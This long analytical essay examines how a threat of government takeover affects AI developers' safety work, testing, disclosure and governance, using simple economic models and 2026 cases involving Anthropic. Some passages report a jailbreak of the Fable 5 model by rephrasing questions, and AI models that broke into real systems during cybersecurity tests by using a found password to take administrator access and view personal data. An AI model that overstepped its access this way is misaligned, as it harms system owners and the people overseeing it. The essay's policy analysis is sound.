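The threat's effect on whether developers withhold dangerous models is harder to predict. Publicly declaring a model too dangerous to release may earn a developer credit with officials, but owners who expect a takeover without compensation also want to sell a finished model while they still can. Cancelling a launch without telling anyone loses the same sales and earns no credit, so the threat should make it rarer.

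### Security

The threat of nationalization generally discourages lasting safety work, but securing model weights is the main exception because it can reassure officials and raise the price in a takeover. A state that plans to take over may value security more than any of the developer's other safety work, because if it wants the models for a military advantage, it loses much of that advantage once a rival has a copy.

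The state might therefore value security more than the owners do. In the earlier example, a dollar of safety work brings the owners $0.30 a year at first and is worth $1.00 to them without a threat. If they face a takeover hazard of 30% a year and expect the state to pay $1.50 for each dollar's worth of security still in use, a dollar spent on security is worth (0.30 + 0.30 × 1.50)/0.60 = $1.25 to them. The threat would then raise security spending even if the developer could do nothing to make a takeover less likely.

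The owners would probably have to negotiate for this premium, because a court award based on market value might not include it. No public case appears to show what a government would pay for secure weights, so the prediction is theoretical.

Some parts of security are also hard to inspect. Inspectors can check equipment more easily than they can judge whether staff would notice a patient intruder or a disloyal colleague. Developers preparing for a government takeover might therefore buy the equipment inspectors look for and neglect the skills needed to use it.

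### Selective disclosure

Companies under scrutiny can also improve their image by choosing what to report. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. It models a company with two projects, each succeeding with probability r. The manager learns each result early with probability θ and decides what to publish. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a failure or doesn't know the result.

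If nobody punishes selective reports, a manager who knows of one success and one failure publishes only the success. A strong enough threat of audits and penalties stops this, but the manager may respond by publishing nothing. When selective reports are too risky, full disclosure is better for the company than silence only if r, the chance that a project succeeds, is below 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the manager learns a result early. If a company's projects succeed 80% of the time and its manager learns half of the results early, the cut-off is 67%, so the company stays silent. If the manager learns 90% of them early, the cut-off is 91% and the company publishes both results.

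Going by Lyon and Maxwell's model, a penalty as large as a takeover could make a developer with a good reputation but patchy knowledge of its own systems publish less. Lyon and Maxwell also find that managers have no incentive to install better internal monitoring, because outsiders become more suspicious of silence once they know the company is well informed. An AI developer might avoid looking for flaws in its own models for the same reason. They see a case for public policies that encourage such monitoring, which would make the threat of an audit more likely to produce full disclosure.

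From 1995 to 2003, American electric utilities in a voluntary federal programme reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions while their actual emissions rose. Emissions fell at utilities that stayed out of the programme. This selective reporting was legal because the rules let participants report successful projects without giving company totals. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes the same practice among companies under growing pressure to report their environmental impacts, where some companies disclose the relatively harmless impacts.

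*Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of related research by Lyon, reports that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. Frontier AI developers are growing very fast and increasingly need officials' goodwill to release a model. But the comparison is loose, because emissions are easier to measure than an AI system's safety, and exaggerated claims about them are easier to expose.

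*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research in the public and private versions of the company's August report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and that the true figure might be higher.

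METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Yet in the August report Anthropic also disclosed some of its own lapses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company interested only in its image would have had good reason to omit that case.

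### How well safety scores track safety

Visible work would do more good if the scores officials see measured safety reliably, but many public benchmarks don't. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to tests of general capability than to one another. One widely reported bias test tracked reasoning ability more closely than it tracked other bias tests.

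Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several separate parts, as Desai and colleagues point out. But it lets a developer choose the benchmark on which its model looks best. A developer can also raise a score in a way that makes the model less useful, because models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

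Even a single refusal score can combine different abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public suite for comparing models. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every item, so the scores barely distinguished between models. On the fourth, HarmBench, a statistical model that assumed one general refusal ability predicted the results worse than one that assumed separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Two developers' models could therefore have the same score even if one was much easier to misuse for something dangerous.

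The benchmarks' omissions may be the larger problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks chosen in advance. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most reported simple pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm people suffer.

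Comparisons between models can also be unreliable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A small improvement that impressed an official might be due to chance.

These findings support the assumption that a researcher working to raise scores may remove less risk than one working on unmeasured problems, but they don't show how much less. They also concern public benchmarks. Government testers with classified information and their own experts may have better measures, and a threat tied to those measures would distort safety work less.

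### Auditors with inside access

An auditor who can see a developer's internal work could tell officials about safety work that would otherwise earn no credit. In the example, suppose that the auditor's reports raised the owners' gain from hidden work by half the percentage that the threat raised their gain from visible work. The developer would keep 52 researchers on hidden work instead of 36, and the accident risk would be 4.3% instead of 4.8%. If the gain from hidden work rose by the full percentage, the split would return to 64 researchers on hidden work and 36 on visible work.

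Inside access helps most when a developer might be trying to fool the auditor. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much they could see and use. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. The amount of data and computing power mattered more than access when the auditor had to measure whether a model treated two groups differently.

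In a third task, detecting lies by language models, limited access to the model's internals helped a great deal, but deeper access added little. The models for the first two tasks were tiny, and Goyal and colleagues did not study audits of a company's research programme or management. Their results show that access to a model's internals can expose some kinds of manipulation, but not that an auditor could recognize good alignment research.

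*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments still use public information, and that developers who share private information can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at the company's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

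An auditor's access to non-public material has nevertheless changed what a developer told the public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with such access, concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and had updated its review to cover those changes. An official reading the revised report would benefit from evidence that only the auditor had seen.

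However, officials may have to accept the auditor's judgement without that evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers and found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Anthropic also made no redactions to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it had the right to block publication.

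If officials cannot see the evidence, they have to trust the auditor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they should not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties. Its willingness to criticize Anthropic's reports suggests that it does not simply approve whatever the company does, but officials deciding on a takeover might still want their own inspectors.

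Some hidden work would be hard to credit even if a trusted auditor had full access. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. An auditor can confirm that a company cancelled a training run, but the managers may have cancelled it because the model was dangerous, the model was disappointing, or they needed the processors for something else.

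## Can careful safety work bring a takeover nearer?

Safety work can alarm officials or get in their way, although a developer that spends on safety to keep the state away assumes that seeing more of this work makes officials less inclined to take over. A test may reveal an ability that could trigger a takeover, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. A public warning about that ability gives supporters of state control evidence from the company itself. A safety restriction may block a use that the armed forces or intelligence agencies want.

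Safety work that brings a takeover nearer raises λ in the formula for a takeover hazard that varies with safety spending. For the hypothetical developer with $300 billion to lose, a rise of half a percentage point in the annual hazard costs the owners about $1.5 billion a year. A single measure can also lower the hazard in one way and raise it in another. Suppose better monitoring lowers the annual risk of a takeover after an accident by 0.4 percentage points, but the reports it produces worry officials enough to add 0.6 points. The net rise of 0.2 points costs the owners about $600 million a year, in addition to the cost of the monitoring.

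In 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US government over a safety restriction and over a flaw that outsiders found in a model. It also publicly declared another model too dangerous for general release. The government put heavy pressure on the company but did not take it over.

### Refusing a military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

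Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and might collect more information about Americans than its users intended if it were used for surveillance. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

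On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors and from other agencies. He also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. By 3 March the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

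Anthropic sued in two courts and got conflicting results. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked both the designation and the federal ban while the case continued (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Supply Chain Security Act, which the government has rarely used, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation, though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

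In March, government lawyers called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. By August they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued mainly that they could not trust the company. The later rulings conflicted too. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation in a divided vote. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to Krumins's (2026) case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

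The dispute is good evidence that a safety restriction can provoke the state, but the government mostly turned the company away, which is the opposite of a takeover. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been much closer to one, because officials would have decided how the military could use Claude even if Anthropic disagreed. Lin pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

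Hegseth may have preferred to exclude Anthropic because the Pentagon could replace it. At the February meeting he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. If only one company could supply what the military needed, officials would have more reason to compel it. A developer's refusal therefore probably adds more to the takeover hazard when the developer is further ahead of its rivals.

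Congress may also limit how the government can punish developers. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by late July a defence bill included a ban on designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The ban would make it safer for a developer to refuse terms, but it would not stop the government from using the Defense Production Act instead.

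### Warning the public about Mythos

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the general public had international effects by mid-May 2026. The Cairo Review reports that when the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing that month, a dialogue on governing frontier models was up for discussion, mainly because of Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give access to about 150 more organizations, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. The blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said many other AI companies might have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards.

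When Anthropic held Mythos back, it accepted that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. The Cairo Review describes this as the central premise of the case for state control. The warning about other companies implies that one careful developer can contain the danger for only a few months. An official who believed both claims could reasonably conclude that the government should control every leading developer, including Anthropic. Porcaro thinks the AI industry might have only itself to blame for any seizure, after telling the public for years that its work was dangerous and that companies could not be trusted to wield such power alone.

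The government's response was milder, since Trump's June executive order left early access to new models voluntary. There were also reports early that month that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, the government was already getting some of what it might want from a takeover, without the cost or lawsuits.

It is hard to say whether the warning raised the risk of a takeover, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Other choices might have brought a takeover nearer than the restricted release did. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, a serious attack using it might have frightened officials far more than the warning did. If the company had kept the model secret, officials who found out later would have had reason to wonder what else it was hiding.

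### The restriction on Fable 5

Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic sold to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. After its release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly found that they could get it to provide information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, though Roytburg notes that, according to some reports, they told Anthropic first. The Commerce Department then imposed its export restriction on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models.

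The White House considered the jailbreak very serious but kept its evidence classified. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. On 14 June dozens of security executives supported the company in a letter organized by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. They considered the ability to find such flaws normal for any model built to write secure code. The Cairo Review says officials may also have had secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos's capabilities, but that this was probably not their main reason for the order. While the evidence stays secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the order was proportionate.

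Anthropic had kept Mythos off the market because of its hacking abilities, which made the company's defence awkward. Semafor observed that experts who told the White House that Fable was not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws risked giving up the moral high ground. A developer that has warned officials about one model may find it harder to reassure them about the next, even if the next one is safer.

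The order gave the state more control over Anthropic's business than the Pentagon dispute had, because it led to every customer losing access to two products. But officials never owned or ran the company, and the restriction was temporary. The Cairo Review expects the episode to strengthen calls for formal reviews, mandatory reporting and clearer government authority over releases. Such measures would be a step in soft nationalization and would affect developers that had no part in the dispute.

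The case shows how quickly a test result can lead to government intervention, though Amazon, not Anthropic, ran the test. Testing less would not have protected Anthropic, since Amazon would have found the weakness anyway. If Anthropic had found and fixed it before the release, officials might have had nothing to act on. Developers have less incentive to let outsiders test their models. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. If outside testers' findings are likely to bring export controls instead, a developer has a reason to give fewer of them access.

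David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that regulation of this kind has a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. Linthicum gave no evidence that OpenAI had changed its plans. The effect of a delay on safety would depend on whether OpenAI used the time to test the model more thoroughly or to look for ways to avoid official attention.

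### What Anthropic told investors

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", Stanciuc reports. It said officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse than others in awarding contracts or staff visas. Anthropic also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the risk that export controls would return. It still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

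Companies routinely warn investors about politics. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) compares Anthropic's warning with one from SpaceX, which told investors that its business depends on good relations with government agencies. SpaceX was worried about losing the government as a customer. Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, so it worries mainly that official hostility will drive away commercial customers and partners.

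The backlash Anthropic describes is a response to its public statements. A developer could avoid much of it by saying less about the dangers of AI while keeping its safeguards and tests. Fear of backlash should therefore discourage advocacy more than safety work, except where the work itself involves a public warning, as it did with Mythos.

Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, while Porcaro thinks the prospectus may omit the risk of a seizure. Both could be right if Anthropic mentions nationalization only in general terms. A warning to investors is weak evidence of how likely managers think a takeover is, because the same document covers human extinction.

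### When it pays not to look

A developer that fears what a test might reveal can decline to run it. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) modelled this choice for a seller of an ordinary product, who can test its quality without buyers knowing whether the test took place. If disclosure is voluntary, the seller tests and publishes all but the worst results, because buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something bad and the seller cannot prove that it never ran the test.

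A law that makes sellers disclose any test results they have can reverse this. Buyers then have good reason to believe that a silent seller doesn't know the product's quality. Because they no longer assume it is hiding a bad result, the seller may prefer not to test.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) found a similar trade-off for product risks. Under mandatory disclosure, consumers learn more of what companies already know, but companies investigate less than they would under voluntary disclosure, because they can't keep quiet about bad results. Either rule can be better for society. The difference between them disappears under strict liability, because a company then pays for the harm its product does whether or not it warned anyone. Strict liability would work poorly for AI, because the worst accidents could cost far more than any developer can pay.

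Suppose a developer can run a test that would bring its owners $2 billion in benefits, such as fewer lawsuits and a more reliable product. There is a 5% chance that the test will reveal an ability that leads the state to take over the company, and the owners would then lose $100 billion without compensation. If the developer must report the result, the test is worth $2 billion − 0.05 × $100 billion = −$3 billion to the owners, so they skip it.

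The owners would still run any test with less than a 2% chance of a finding that triggers a takeover. The threat of takeover therefore does not deter most routine testing, but it discourages the tests most likely to reveal a trigger, which are the ones officials most need. Skipping those tests is wasteful for society, because the owners count the whole $100 billion as a loss even though most of that value passes to the state in a takeover.

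A developer may also test superficially instead of skipping the test. Suppose a superficial test brings $1.5 billion in benefits and has only a 1% chance of finding the dangerous ability. It is worth $1.5 billion − $1 billion = $0.5 billion to the owners, so they would choose it over both the full test and no test. The company could then truthfully report that it had tested the model and found nothing alarming.

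Secrecy would restore the owners' incentive to run the full test, but it would also keep officials from learning about the danger. If the owners could be sure of hiding a bad result, the test would be worth the full $2 billion to them. They would still run it if the chance of a leak were below 40%. The June executive order's confidentiality rules may keep a bad result from rivals and the public, but they do not hide it from the officials who might order a takeover.

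### Why skipping the test can backfire

The calculation above assumes that a developer loses nothing by staying ignorant. The table shows how changing that assumption or another one affects the owners' expected gain.

| Case | Full test ($ billion) | No test ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must report the result | −3.0 | 0 |
| Compensation reduces the loss to $30 billion | +0.5 | 0 |
| Skipping the test brings an expected penalty of $4 billion | −3.0 | −4.0 |
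| If the danger exists, a 70% chance that it comes out anyway | −3.0 | −3.5 |
| A 50% chance that it comes out anyway, with a late discovery costing $150 billion | −3.0 | −3.75 |

A government can make testing compulsory. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping the test has to be more than $3 billion, and it could be a large fine or a ban on releasing the model. Making developers test thoroughly is harder, because a developer that fears what a test might find will do no more than the rules require. Independent testers with enough access and time could reduce this problem, because they wouldn't lose a company if they found a danger.

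Officials may also treat a developer's silence as bad news, much as buyers do in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. Loss of visibility is one of The Cairo Review's four triggers, and a developer that cannot say whether its model is dangerous gives officials little to rely on. This pressure to test works best for known dangers such as hacking, where officials know which tests a developer could have run. They are less likely to notice a missing test for a danger that nobody outside the company has thought of.

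If the developer misses a danger, it may still come to light later in worse circumstances, because rivals, customers, government testers and criminals all examine released models. Officials who learned of a dangerous ability from an attack would probably respond more harshly than if the company had reported it before release, and they might suspect that the managers had known. In the last row of the table, a late discovery costs 50% more than an early one, so the owners run the test even though the danger would have only a 50% chance of coming to light without it.

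The government can encourage testing by responding mildly to dangers that developers report themselves. If a bad result led to a delay costing the owners $20 billion instead of a takeover costing $100 billion, the test would be worth $1 billion to them, so they would run it. But they would have to trust officials to keep to the milder response even if the finding was frightening. The Fable 5 order gives developers some reason to doubt this, because officials used export controls over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

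So far Anthropic has disclosed some bad results without a government takeover. It told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

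Those break-ins happened because Anthropic was testing the models, so a test can cause an incident as well as reveal a danger. A developer can reduce that risk by isolating its tests from real systems. Isolation costs far less than a takeover and still lets the developer learn what its models can do.

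## Do developers that value safety for its own sake respond differently?

Owners who care only about money lose interest in safety work once the state is likely to collect the benefits. Some people who run AI developers say money is not their main concern. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and to "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Founders, trustees or staff who mean this would still care whether AI was safe after the state took over the company, so they would have a reason to fund safety work that outlasts their ownership.

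### Counting the benefits after a takeover

Suppose again that a dollar of safety work brings the owners b dollars a year at first. It also benefits other people, and g is what that benefit is worth, per year at first, to whoever sets the developer's budget. For owners who care only about money, g is zero. After a takeover the owners' income from the work stops, but other people may go on benefiting. Let τ (tau) be the share of their benefit that continues under the state. The value of the dollar of work is then

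value = (b + λκ)/(r + δ + λ) + [g/(r + δ)] × (r + δ + τλ)/(r + δ + λ).

The first part is the value to profit-seeking owners under a fixed takeover hazard, and the second is the value the developer places on other people's safety. If τ is 1, the second part reduces to g/(r + δ), which does not depend on the hazard. A developer that funds research only for the public's sake, and expects the state to use it equally well, therefore has no reason to change its spending when a takeover becomes more likely.

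With b = 0.06, g = 0.24, r = 0.10 and δ = 0.20, the work is worth 20 cents to profit-seeking owners, who would refuse to fund it, and exactly $1.00 to the developer that also values public safety. The table shows how a takeover threat without compensation changes the $1.00 value.

| After a takeover, the state... | τ | Value at a 5% hazard | Value at a 30% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| spreads the work to other developers | 1.5 | $1.03 | $1.10 |
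| uses it as the developer would have | 1 | $0.97 | $0.90 |
| loses half of its benefit | 0.5 | $0.91 | $0.70 |
| discards it | 0 | $0.86 | $0.50 |
| uses it for harmful ends | −0.5 | $0.80 | $0.30 |

If the state would discard the work, this developer responds exactly as profit-seeking owners do. Without compensation, the threat raises the value of the work only if τ is above 1 + b/g, which is 1.25 here, so the state would have to get over 25% more public benefit from the research than the developer would have. That could happen if the state took over several companies and made them all use the best company's methods.

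### Working against a deadline

A developer that distrusts the state may also hurry. Suppose a research project costs $100 million now but would cost only $70 million in three years, when AI systems can do more of the work. The managers value the result at $150 million whenever it arrives. Ignoring discounting, they would rather wait and gain $80 million than start now and gain $50 million. But with a takeover hazard of 20% a year, they have only a 55% chance of still being in charge then. If the state would never do the project, waiting has an expected value of $44 million, so they start now.

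Publishing the research is another way to make it survive a takeover, since the state cannot easily withdraw a method that researchers everywhere have read, but it also lets rivals copy the method. If publication halves b but raises τ from 0 to 0.5 in the example, it increases the value of the work from 50 to 65 cents at a hazard of 30%. At a hazard of 5%, it lowers the value from 86 to 83 cents, unless the managers also count the benefit of rivals using the method sooner.

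MP (2026), in an essay written with Claude, attributes this motive to Anthropic, suggesting that the company publishes alignment research so that it will survive a nationalization that is probably coming. The essay offers no evidence from inside the company, and the moderators of the online forum LessWrong rejected it, partly for its reliance on AI, but it illustrates where the reasoning can lead. MP also argues that the leading developer at the time of a takeover will shape the safety culture of the state project, so a company that cares about safety should build powerful models as fast as it can. On that view, spending on capabilities is a kind of safety spending, and the prospect of nationalization could speed up development at the most safety-minded company. MP concedes that this may be "the most elaborate rationalization for doing what's profitable anyway".

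### Leaving the work to the state

The managers decide differently about the $100 million project if they expect the state to do it after a takeover. Waiting then gives them a 55% chance of $80 million and a 45% chance of the full $150 million at the state's expense, for an expected value of about $112 million. They therefore wait, and the research arrives at least three years late.

Economists have studied the same temptation among people who give to charity. If the state taxes donors $100 and spends it on a cause, those who care only about how much the cause receives will give $100 less, and the total stays the same. James Andreoni (1990) argued that most donors are impure altruists, who also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving. Government money doesn't replace that feeling, so they reduce their gifts by less than $100. In an experiment Andreoni published in 1993, people cut their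 gifts by about 71 cents for each dollar that the experimenters took from them and gave to the common cause.

The effect should be much weaker for AI developers. Donors in these studies respond to money the state is already spending, while a developer can only guess what the state would do after a takeover that may never happen. If the chance of nationalization is 5% a year, the company will probably still be private in five years, and nobody else will have done the work. Many safety researchers also want to solve the problem themselves, which is close to Andreoni's warm glow. They would keep working even if they expected the state to duplicate their results or throw them away.

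However, government funding can also displace private funding by changing what recipients do. Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) found that American charities lost about 75 cents in donations for each dollar they received in government grants, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. Safety teams inside an AI developer have to argue for processors and staff every year. If officials announced a national alignment programme, those teams might argue less forcefully, or managers might have a new reason to refuse them.

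### What a state project would need

Whether a developer could safely leave the work to the state depends on how the state would run its project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to describe what a US government project to build AGI would need. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position there on whether the government should start one.

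The project would have separate teams for different approaches to alignment, because nobody knows which will work. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run that seemed dangerous, but keeping it halted would need approval from more senior people. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access, the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve the safety case.

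Much of this would build on what companies have already done. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse takes the reporting intervals from company safety frameworks, which at the time called for new tests after a twofold increase in effective computing power at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. But Hastings-Woodhouse finds most of the companies' danger thresholds too vague and many of their tests too easy, and concludes that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for much more advanced models. A developer that did this work now would save the state project years, so τ could be high for tests, thresholds and safety cases.

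Unlike a private developer, the state could set a single standard for when to pause without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. It could then make better use of safety work that a company might ignore under competitive pressure, though it might feel the same pressure from China. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a badly designed state project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would.

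### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

The state would inherit a developer's code, test results and documents, but it could not make the researchers stay. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they learned it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Judging whether an AI system is hiding something may depend on similar experience, although nobody appears to have measured how much of a developer's safety knowledge is tacit.

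Suppose half the benefit of a safety method comes from documents that the state keeps, while the other half depends on skilled staff, 60% of whom leave. Then τ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the dollar of work in the example is worth 78 cents at a 30% hazard. Raising τ to 0.9 through better documentation and training would add 8 cents at that hazard, but only about 2 cents at a 5% hazard. A developer that cares what happens after a takeover should therefore spend more on making its methods easy to hand over as the takeover gets closer.

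Researchers at the richest developers can afford to leave. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, and that those who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Many might stay with a state project they thought was careful, but if they distrusted it, the government could do little to keep them by offering more pay.

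Some developers may fear that the state would use their safety work for purposes they oppose. Alignment research makes a model better at doing what its controllers want, and after a state takeover those controllers would be government officials. For example, research that made Claude reliable enough for autonomous warfare would remove one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing to let the Pentagon use it that way. Managers who expected such uses might assign this research a negative τ and cut it, while continuing to fund work that is useful under any owner, such as detecting deception.

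### Anthropic's trust and founders

Good intentions affect spending only if the people who hold them control the budget. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a duty to balance profit against its public purpose. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from law professor Stavros Gadinis. When Elon Musk made a very high offer for Twitter in 2022, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was wrong for the job. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

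Anthropic's directors could use the same freedom in talks with the government. They might reject a generous offer from officials they distrusted, or accept a lower price in return for pause rules and protection for staff who raise concerns. But they could not refuse a compulsory takeover. The law also doesn't specify how much they must spend on safety, and the experts Ortutay interviewed think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures public benefit.

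The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, is meant to hold the directors to the company's purpose. According to Ortutay, it directly elects only three of the seven directors. It can elect a fourth only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, though reports often describe the trust as appointing all four. The trustees can't make everyday decisions, so if managers cut the safety budget, the trustees' main remedy would be to replace directors, and they might not be able to replace a majority.

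The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, so any one founder can block this. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over, for instance, delaying a model for two months of extra tests. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

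For now, Anthropic's safety spending depends mostly on what its founders want. Each has a stake worth more than $20 billion, but they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with $20 billion who honors that pledge would keep $4 billion, so an unpaid takeover would cost the founder personally much less than the stake is worth. The causes the founder wanted to support would lose the other $16 billion. Even generous founders may therefore try hard to avoid an unpaid takeover, so they have some of the same incentives as owners who want the money for themselves.

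### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers. Before agreeing not to oppose the company's restructuring in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured the nonprofit's right to appoint and remove every director of the business. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits.

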